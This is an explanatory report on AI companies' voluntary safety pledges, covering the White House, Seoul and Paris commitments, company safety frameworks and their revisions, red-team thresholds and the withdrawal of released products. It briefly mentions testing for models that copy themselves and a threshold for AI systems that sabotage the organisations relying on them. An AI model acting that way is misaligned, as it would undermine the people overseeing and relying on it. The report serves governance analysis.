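# Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies: stopping unsafe products, outside testing and content labels

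## What companies have promised, and how a voluntary commitment works

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. Since 2023 the main developers of artificial intelligence have promised governments and the public that they will test their systems for dangers before release, let outsiders test them too, and mark the images and audio that the systems generate. In 2024 some of them also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. In nearly every case the company itself decides what its promise means and whether it has kept it, which makes it hard to know whether such promises change what companies do.

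Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, said on 26 October 2023 that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He was speaking at the Royal Society in London, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. He argued that the companies did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they had an incentive to build the best models fastest. In his view, only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

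Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead of calling for a law, he announced a government AI Safety Institute to examine new models. This added an outside check, but the institute still depended on the companies for access to their models, which Sunak described as something they had "trusted the UK with". The complaint that companies were marking their own homework was still current three years later. When six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves".

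### One pledge, from the signing onward

The eight promises that the White House obtained in 2023 show how a voluntary commitment works in practice. The Biden administration brought the companies together and announced the result on 21 July. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note on the announcement, names the first seven signatories, meaning the companies that put their names to the text: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text itself, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), runs to a few pages. In plain words, the companies promised to:

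1. Attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and have independent experts do the same, before major releases. The name for this is red-teaming. The testers were to look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at hacking, at control of physical systems, at models copying themselves, and at bias.
2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and with governments.
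3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and from disloyal staff. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run it.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, for instance through a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment under set rules.
5. Develop ways for people to tell that audio or images came from AI. A company could use a watermark (a hidden signal in the content), provenance metadata (a signed record of how someone made the file), or both.
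6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, including the safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a product it finds unsafe. The White House wrote in the preamble that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but the commitments themselves are to test and report. A company could red-team a model, find it dangerous, publish the finding, release the model anyway, and still argue that it had kept all eight commitments.

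In the July text, promises about particular models also applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, so the promises excluded every model already on the market and any new model that only equalled GPT-4. This was a higher bar than the usual meaning of "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. A company whose models never surpassed its strongest rival's could have signed without ever having to red-team them.

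The administration changed this clause when it announced a second group of eight signatories in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the new wording, which measured a new model against the company's own most advanced one. A company well behind the leaders now had to test its next flagship, but it still did not have to test a new model that was no stronger than its last one. Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen.

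The text of the commitments left each company a good deal of room to decide for itself what it had agreed to. For example, companies promised to keep model weights in an "appropriately secure environment" and committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions to grade the signatories. The sixteen companies averaged 53 per cent. Some promises also suited some signatories badly. Guarding model weights has little relevance for a company that mostly uses other people's models.

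The government set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. Only the sixth promise requires a company to publish anything, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept the other seven. A company that protects its model weights well even has a security reason not to reveal how. And when a company can show that it does something it promised, the pledge may not be the cause. For example, OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do this kind of testing.

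There are reasonable arguments for wording the commitments loosely. Voluntary measures let companies try different methods, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and one text can serve in countries with very different laws. In mid-2023 there was also no agreed method for red-teaming a large model, and the White House text describes safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". These arguments support leaving the method open, but they don't explain why nobody was given the job of checking compliance. The administration could have let each company choose its own tests and still asked for a public account of them after six months, which is close to what Wang and colleagues recommend for future pledges.

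The pledge was meant to be temporary. The companies intended it to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House called it "only a first step" towards binding obligations. A White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced that an executive order was coming and that the administration would pursue legislation. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) also treated the pledge as an interim measure, warning that binding rules would take time and crediting it with "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. President Biden signed the executive order that October, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI, and no one has withdrawn the commitments.

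### The main pledges since 2023

Later pledges vary in subject and in who requested them. In the table, a "safety framework" is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. It usually sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or stop.

| Pledge | Who asked | Who signed | Main promises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
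| White House commitments, July 2023 | The Biden administration | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | Testing, security, labelling and public reports | Nobody |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 governments | No fixed list; companies choose to follow it | Eleven actions, from risk testing to content labels | Nobody verifies; since 2025 companies can file reports on themselves with the OECD |
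| Munich election accord, February 2024 | The companies themselves, at the Munich Security Conference | 20 technology companies at the launch | To detect and counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | To publish a safety framework, and to halt if risks stay above its thresholds | Nobody; companies report on themselves |
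| White House accord, September 2026 | The Trump administration, with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg | 6 companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | President Macron of France | 9 or 10 companies, and several governments | Outside evaluation "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | No new body; national authorities where they have set standards |

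Organisations can join some of these commitments after they are published. For example, the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and had added more organisations by February 2025.

A government pressed companies for promises in 2023, but the September 2026 accord reportedly began with a signatory, which the "who asked" column doesn't show. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg thought of the accord after a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and circulated the draft himself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support, and administration officials reportedly had a hand in the wording. The accord filled one page and contained no penalties and no timeline. If the reports are right, a signatory largely chose the commitments and also judges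 whether it has kept them. Zuckerberg described the accord modestly to reporters, saying "this is a start" and that the whole industry could come to it.

In early December, the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, the first of which is 31 December 2026. LaCasse points out in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what happens to a company that misses one. Still, a deadline gives outsiders something definite to look for, and the 2023 commitments had none.

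### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the most recent of the six pledges at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, with about 50 people joining by video. Official copies of it differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies, with a note that the list was still open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian copy lacks the last two words.

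Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft signed in Paris but had not signed the White House accord, even though its chief executive attended the lunch there. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Companies can evidently choose which pledges to sign, so no single text covers all the leading AI developers.

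For the companies that did sign, a lot depends on the qualifying phrases. Developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets some outsiders test its models could fairly read this as a promise to keep doing so. Developers also promise to build in a way to shut down any model they control, even one that is still in training or that only their own staff use. That is more specific than anything in the 2023 text, but it includes no rule for when to shut a model down. It also cannot cover a model whose weights other people have already downloaded, and several signatories, including Mistral AI, publish weights for anyone to download.

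The firmest language concerns "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under their oversight. Where a regulator has set standards, this mostly repeats an existing duty, and elsewhere there is nothing yet to comply with. The signatories also committed themselves to sharing information about incidents, reporting them and giving early warning. On how to do this, they only recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no common limits on risk and no deadlines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and the wording makes it difficult to disagree.

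Within the month, on 4 December, a British charity called the Ditchley Foundation published another text, the Dumfries House Principles. These are ten statements of value that grew out of a meeting King Charles called in September. Press reports name Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but the charity's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), refers to participants who contributed. It also disclaims any aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". The principles are so general that it would be hard to say what would count as breaking them.

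### Pledges, codes and company policies

People use the phrase "voluntary commitments" for three things that work quite differently.

Each pledge in the table is a single text with many signatories. The main strength of a shared pledge is that no company can rewrite it alone. But every signatory has to accept the wording, and wording that suits both a chipmaker and a chatbot company will tend to be loose.

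A voluntary code can also accompany a law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act. Signatories can use the code as evidence that they comply, while other companies have to show compliance by other means. The Commission can check compliance, and since August 2026 it has had the power to fine providers of these models.

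Companies also write their own policies, above all safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These policies can be much more exact than a shared pledge, because a company can name a particular danger, a test for it and a response without anyone else's agreement. It can also change the policy on its own, and all three companies have since revised theirs. Company policies can overlap with shared pledges, as when the Seoul signatories promised as a group that each would write a safety framework but left each company to set its own thresholds.

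## The promise not to build or release a model that cannot be made safe

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. None of the other shared pledges goes this far. The press called it a kill switch. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, described a policy of halting work on the most advanced models once they passed certain risk thresholds. He thought it unclear how well this could work, since the agreement had no legal weight and defined no thresholds.

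The Seoul signatories promised to decide whether to go on building a model and whether to release it, and nobody outside the company can make that decision for it. The nickname "kill switch" is misleading because a kill switch turns off a machine that is already running, and the signatories did not promise to install anything. The text also has no separate rule for withdrawing a product that people already use. In the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe" and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

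### From a named danger to a stop

Under the halting promise, a company must add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of danger, and must stop if no safeguards are good enough. The UK government's published text contains six steps, though it does not number them this way.

| Step | What the signatories promised | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the intolerable risks | To give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose a risk they could not accept | The company, with input from "trusted actors" |
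| Set thresholds | To define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how they chose it | The company, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
| Test | To assess a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company, which considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Apply safeguards | To explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights | The company |
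| Judge the remaining risk | To continue only if they assess that the risk left over stays below the threshold | The company |
| Stop | Not to develop or deploy the model if safeguards cannot achieve this | The company |

Governments and outside evaluators can advise on the early steps but cannot overrule the company at any of them. The signatories promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the steps, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Each company decides for itself when that exception applies.

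The last step also leaves companies some leeway. A company has to stop only if safeguards "cannot be applied", so one that expects to find a good enough safeguard soon can argue that it has not reached that point. The opening of the text also allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided that they give their reasons publicly. The halting promise is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading, a company could rewrite that promise, publish an explanation and remain within the Seoul commitments.

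### How one test result can mean "stop" or "release"

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on choices the Seoul text leaves open. Suppose a company wants to be sure its chatbot will not give usable help with making a biological weapon. It adds safeguards and hires testers to get around them. It sets its threshold at 10 per cent, so it will not release the model if more than one attack in ten would succeed. The testers make 400 attempts, and 28 of them (7 per cent) succeed.

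That is below the threshold, but 400 attempts are only a sample. The standard error of the measured rate is the square root of 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 400, or about 1.3 percentage points. A conventional 95 per cent interval extends roughly twice as far, 2.5 points, on each side, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5 per cent. Real attackers may also be more skilled or more patient than the hired testers, and the company might add a safety margin to allow for this. Its rule would then be to release the model only if

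measured rate + sampling error + safety margin < threshold.

| Rule the invented company adopts | Figure to compare with 10 per cent | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate alone | 7 | Release |
| Measured rate plus sampling error | 7 + 2.5 = 9.5 | Release |
| The same, plus a margin of 2 points | 7 + 2.5 + 2 = 11.5 | Stop |

Once the company allows for sampling error, any margin above half a point changes the decision from "release" to "stop". The test can't establish how large the margin should be, because that depends on how much better real attackers are than the testers, which nobody in the example has measured. The people who choose the margin may already know how it would affect the launch. Even with no margin, the company could truthfully announce that it had tested the model against its threshold and the model had passed.

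Anthropic has run into this difficulty. Its 2023 policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, intended to ensure that its tests gave warning while a model was still well short of the danger level. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step, which can make a model look weaker than it is. The company considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It then replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to make informal estimates, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. That may well be correct, but the change left outsiders with no number to check.

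### What the published frameworks say about stopping

The strength of the promise to halt depends on what each company wrote in its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had promised to publish one but had not. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had also helped one of the 12 companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework.

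They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted each by its importance. They then scored 12 companies' frameworks on each criterion, from 0 per cent (not mentioned) to 100 per cent. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, followed by G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers used a demanding benchmark that describes no existing AI company, so the low marks alone don't prove negligence. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent. At least one company had already put each of those practices in writing, so it is hard to argue that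 they are impossible to promise. It is less certain that a single company could carry them all out. Stelling and colleagues note that a smaller developer may find it easy to publish an ambitious promise that it faces little pressure to act on.

On the halting promise itself, no company scored above 50 per cent. Four reached that mark, each with a gap:

- OpenAI committed to halt further development at its highest level of danger, but did not address withdrawal of a model already in use.
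- Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about release.
- Meta committed to stop if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that merely matched a dangerous one already on the market might not qualify.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

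The other eight scored 25 per cent or less. Most frameworks qualified their language on pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and senior executives usually had final authority. OpenAI's leadership, for example, makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

The companies were even vaguer about how much risk they would accept. A usable limit needs both a severity and a probability, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. None of the 12 frameworks combined the two. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be for it to stop. xAI gave a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage for misuse, but no limit for loss of control over a model. The companies also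 set no measurable standard for their safeguards, like the 10 per cent in the invented example, so in practice they had even more freedom than the invented company.

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on their study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In February 2025 xAI had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had removed that commitment, changed "would" to "may" throughout, and dropped specific capability thresholds that appeared in its draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The next version dropped this example and referred only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Stelling and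 colleagues accept that such edits may reflect learning, or may affect only the public document, but outsiders can't tell whether a change improves or weakens a commitment unless the companies publish their reasons.

The researchers acknowledge that their study has limits. They graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company scores badly if it publishes little, and a company with a well-written promise scores well even if it breaks that promise. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The researchers also gave companies credit for having a threshold, even one that was far too high. Because stopping is only one of 65 criteria, the overall ranking is a poor guide to which company would actually stop.

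### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best documented case, because the company has kept a public record of nine versions since September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 applied to the models of the time, and level 3 would apply once a model could, for example, give serious help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. The company left level 4 and above largely undefined, planning to define them as models approached those levels.

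Anthropic put level 3 into effect for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says that the need to comply led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and it is some of the better evidence that an if-then rule can change what a company does. Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard that month, so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It explained that a few employees capable of theft added little to the danger at that level, which was more likely to come from many users getting past the safeguards. This explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic changed the standard just as it first had to meet it.

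The next levels were harder to assess. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite.

Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. In its place, Anthropic divided the policy into things it would do on its own and recommendations for the whole industry, which it would no longer commit to following alone. It added three main devices:

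- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safeguards. The company grades itself on these goals and does not treat them as hard commitments.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it believes that the benefits justify the risks.
- Outside experts review the Risk Reports in certain circumstances.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action, and governments had moved slowly. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible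 for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called its own top standard of security for model weights, meant to resist the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

In the policy itself, the company argues that if one careful developer paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise anticipating a conflict between safety and competition, before it had ever had to pause to keep that promise.

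Stelling and colleagues noted that the rewrite removed the unilateral commitment to pause, but judged it better than the unexplained edits by xAI and Google DeepMind because Anthropic published extensive reasons. If a company no longer intends to keep a promise, the public is better off knowing, and a government that was relying on the promise can stop doing so. But explaining the change does not replace the lost commitment. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive and rivals are catching up, which is the situation that version 3.0 exempts. The competition in 2026 was also foreseeable, since Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge without such an exemption in its headline promise, and in 2024, when it signed the Seoul text, which has no exception for what competitors do.

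Readers also asked whether the company could still pause. In version 3.1 (April 2026), the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is without such a policy.

The replacement still has some substance. One roadmap goal from February 2026 was for Anthropic to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. The company assessed this itself, but against a date and a description that it had published in advance.

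### The version now in force, and the clauses about rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and on 2 December Anthropic still listed it as the current version. It contains a limited form of the halting promise, in an appendix on competitors. All of it concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The company promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations:

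1. Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay until it can, unless it loses its lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

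The most likely situation seems to fall between these two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless or just secretive. The policy doesn't require a delay in that case. But if the company believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk from its rivals, it must publish its analysis of the competition. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. This is a real check on the chief executive, though both bodies are part of the company's own structure.

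Anthropic was not the first to make its safeguards depend on what other companies did. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues found a similar provision in Anthropic's earlier policy. If a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Google DeepMind added a provision of this kind in the third version of its framework.

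Each clause makes sense for a single company. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, withholding it achieves little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made the related point that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But risk can build up when several companies have such clauses. Suppose company A lowers its safeguards because company B has none. Company C can then point to both to justify lowering its own, and a fourth company can point to all three. Each step adds only a little risk, but the total can grow substantially without any company having to admit that it broke its promise. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment would at least make this process visible.

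### Two decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in discovering them.

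The safety policy does not seem to have required this restriction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect on 2 April. The current version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. None of them covers helping a user to break into computers, and the changelog does not show that the company removed a hacking threshold after April. Anthropic's actions nonetheless resemble the Seoul sequence. It identified a danger, limited access, and in June released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes restrain itself at a cost, but weak evidence for thresholds written in advance, because the danger that led to the restriction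 was not on the list.

In November Anthropic said it had met one of its own thresholds, the one for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus that the company filed on 10 November for its stock-market listing. The company made this judgement "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not observed such acceleration in its current models.

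There are two ways to meet that threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together amount to a ninefold advance. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold advance (9 × 9).

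People who looked at similar evidence reached different conclusions. The independent evaluator METR examined the company's August Risk Report with access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If so, the company's announcement came almost four months late. On 8 July, a week before the date METR looked at, Anthropic had revised the definition to specify that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. In its 9 November report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this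 assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this can be consistent with the prospectus, since the report concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the expected course of research.

The distinction matters in practice because several of the policy's duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, and a model counts as one if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. Meeting the threshold through expected progress does not clearly make any existing model highly capable. For the threshold itself, the policy lists several tasks: ambitious security projects, complete records of AI development with AI systems checking them for problems, systematic tests of how the models behave, and Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It does not require the company to stop. Only the appendix on competitors would require a delay, and only if Anthropic had the necessary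 evidence about its rivals.

Twenty days after the filing, the company announced a delay anyway. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), it moved the start of pre-training, the first main stage of building a new model, from November to January. It wanted the delay of six weeks or more so that it could strengthen its security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, and that the announcement came as criticism grew from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

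Anthropic paused some of its work within weeks of meeting a threshold, roughly as a reader of the 2023 pledge would have expected. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not say that the policy required the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and as a demonstration of its belief in principles that he wants Congress to make law. Anthropic can therefore end the pause when it likes without breaking the policy. In the same essay, Amodei called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he attached no threshold or test to that statement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues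 that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

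## Switching off a product after release

Some harms become apparent only once people are using a product. The company can then switch it off, roll it back to an earlier version or restrict what it does. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call sets a rule for when to do so. Companies have taken these steps anyway, often within days, and have usually explained why.

### What it takes to withdraw a product

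If an update makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice, someone has to notice, and someone with enough authority has to decide that the problem justifies the disruption of withdrawing the chatbot. Engineers need a quick way to withdraw it, and the company has to warn customers who have built their own products on the model.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted a procedure for switching off a released model from the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. They argued that testing before release will always miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model long after launch. A company therefore has to keep watching its own logs, but the first warning may come from outside. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a developer learns from journalists that political groups have been using its model to destabilise a small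 country.

One recommendation is that companies put one team in charge of the whole process and write down in advance what should trigger a response. Otherwise staff may spend the first hours of an emergency working out who is allowed to act. Some restrictions could also take effect automatically when a failure is likely to spread before staff can meet to discuss it.

Shutting a product down completely is the most drastic option. A company can also block particular users, limit the number of requests, disable a feature, filter the model's answers or forbid a risky use. It can keep a list of customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it. Rolling back to an older model is often the simplest remedy, but it doesn't help if the older model has the same fault.

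Withdrawing a product becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Few customers had built anything on either. Removing an established model could break other companies' products and drive those companies to a competitor, and in some industries it could endanger lives. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to include the right to restrict a model in their contracts and to arrange fallback systems in advance.

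Switching off a system does not undo what it has already done. A bank that retires a faulty credit model still has to find the applicants the model wrongly turned down. *AI Debris* (2026) recommends formal procedures for tracing and repairing such damage, and warns against "paper compliance", where an organisation has the right documents but nobody able to act on them. The documents are often incomplete too. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for written procedures to limit access, suspend a customer, retire a model version and, in a catastrophe, close the platform. It found four vendors that offered some of these procedures.

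### Hosted models and downloaded weights

All these measures depend on the developer still controlling the model. With a hosted model, the weights are stored on servers run by the developer or a cloud partner, and users send their questions to those servers. The developer can route the questions to a different model, or stop answering them, without changing anything on users' computers.

If a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run their own copies. The developer can delete the download page and change the licence for future users, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can remove safeguards or pass the files on. Meta, for example, took down the public demonstration of Galactica but left the weights available to researchers. O'Brien and colleagues limited their framework to hosted models because they considered restrictions on open models "largely unenforceable".

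Publishing a model's weights has benefits, including that customers can keep using the model if its developer changes its mind about offering it. But publication is very hard to reverse, so developers need to be cautious before release. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to release models in phases or keep them behind an interface while looking for misuse. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and offered GPT-3 and GPT-4 through an interface it controlled.

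This difference was central to the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that the state legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have legally required developers to have an off switch for models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to describe in writing when it would do so. It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

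Supporters of California's SB 1047, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the bill was a reasonable minimum for companies that were themselves warning of catastrophic risks. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford objected that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might have to shut it down. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. This answered much of her objection but exempted the copies that would be hardest to stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous in risky settings. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, has no shutdown clause.

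### Five withdrawals, and one that a government ordered

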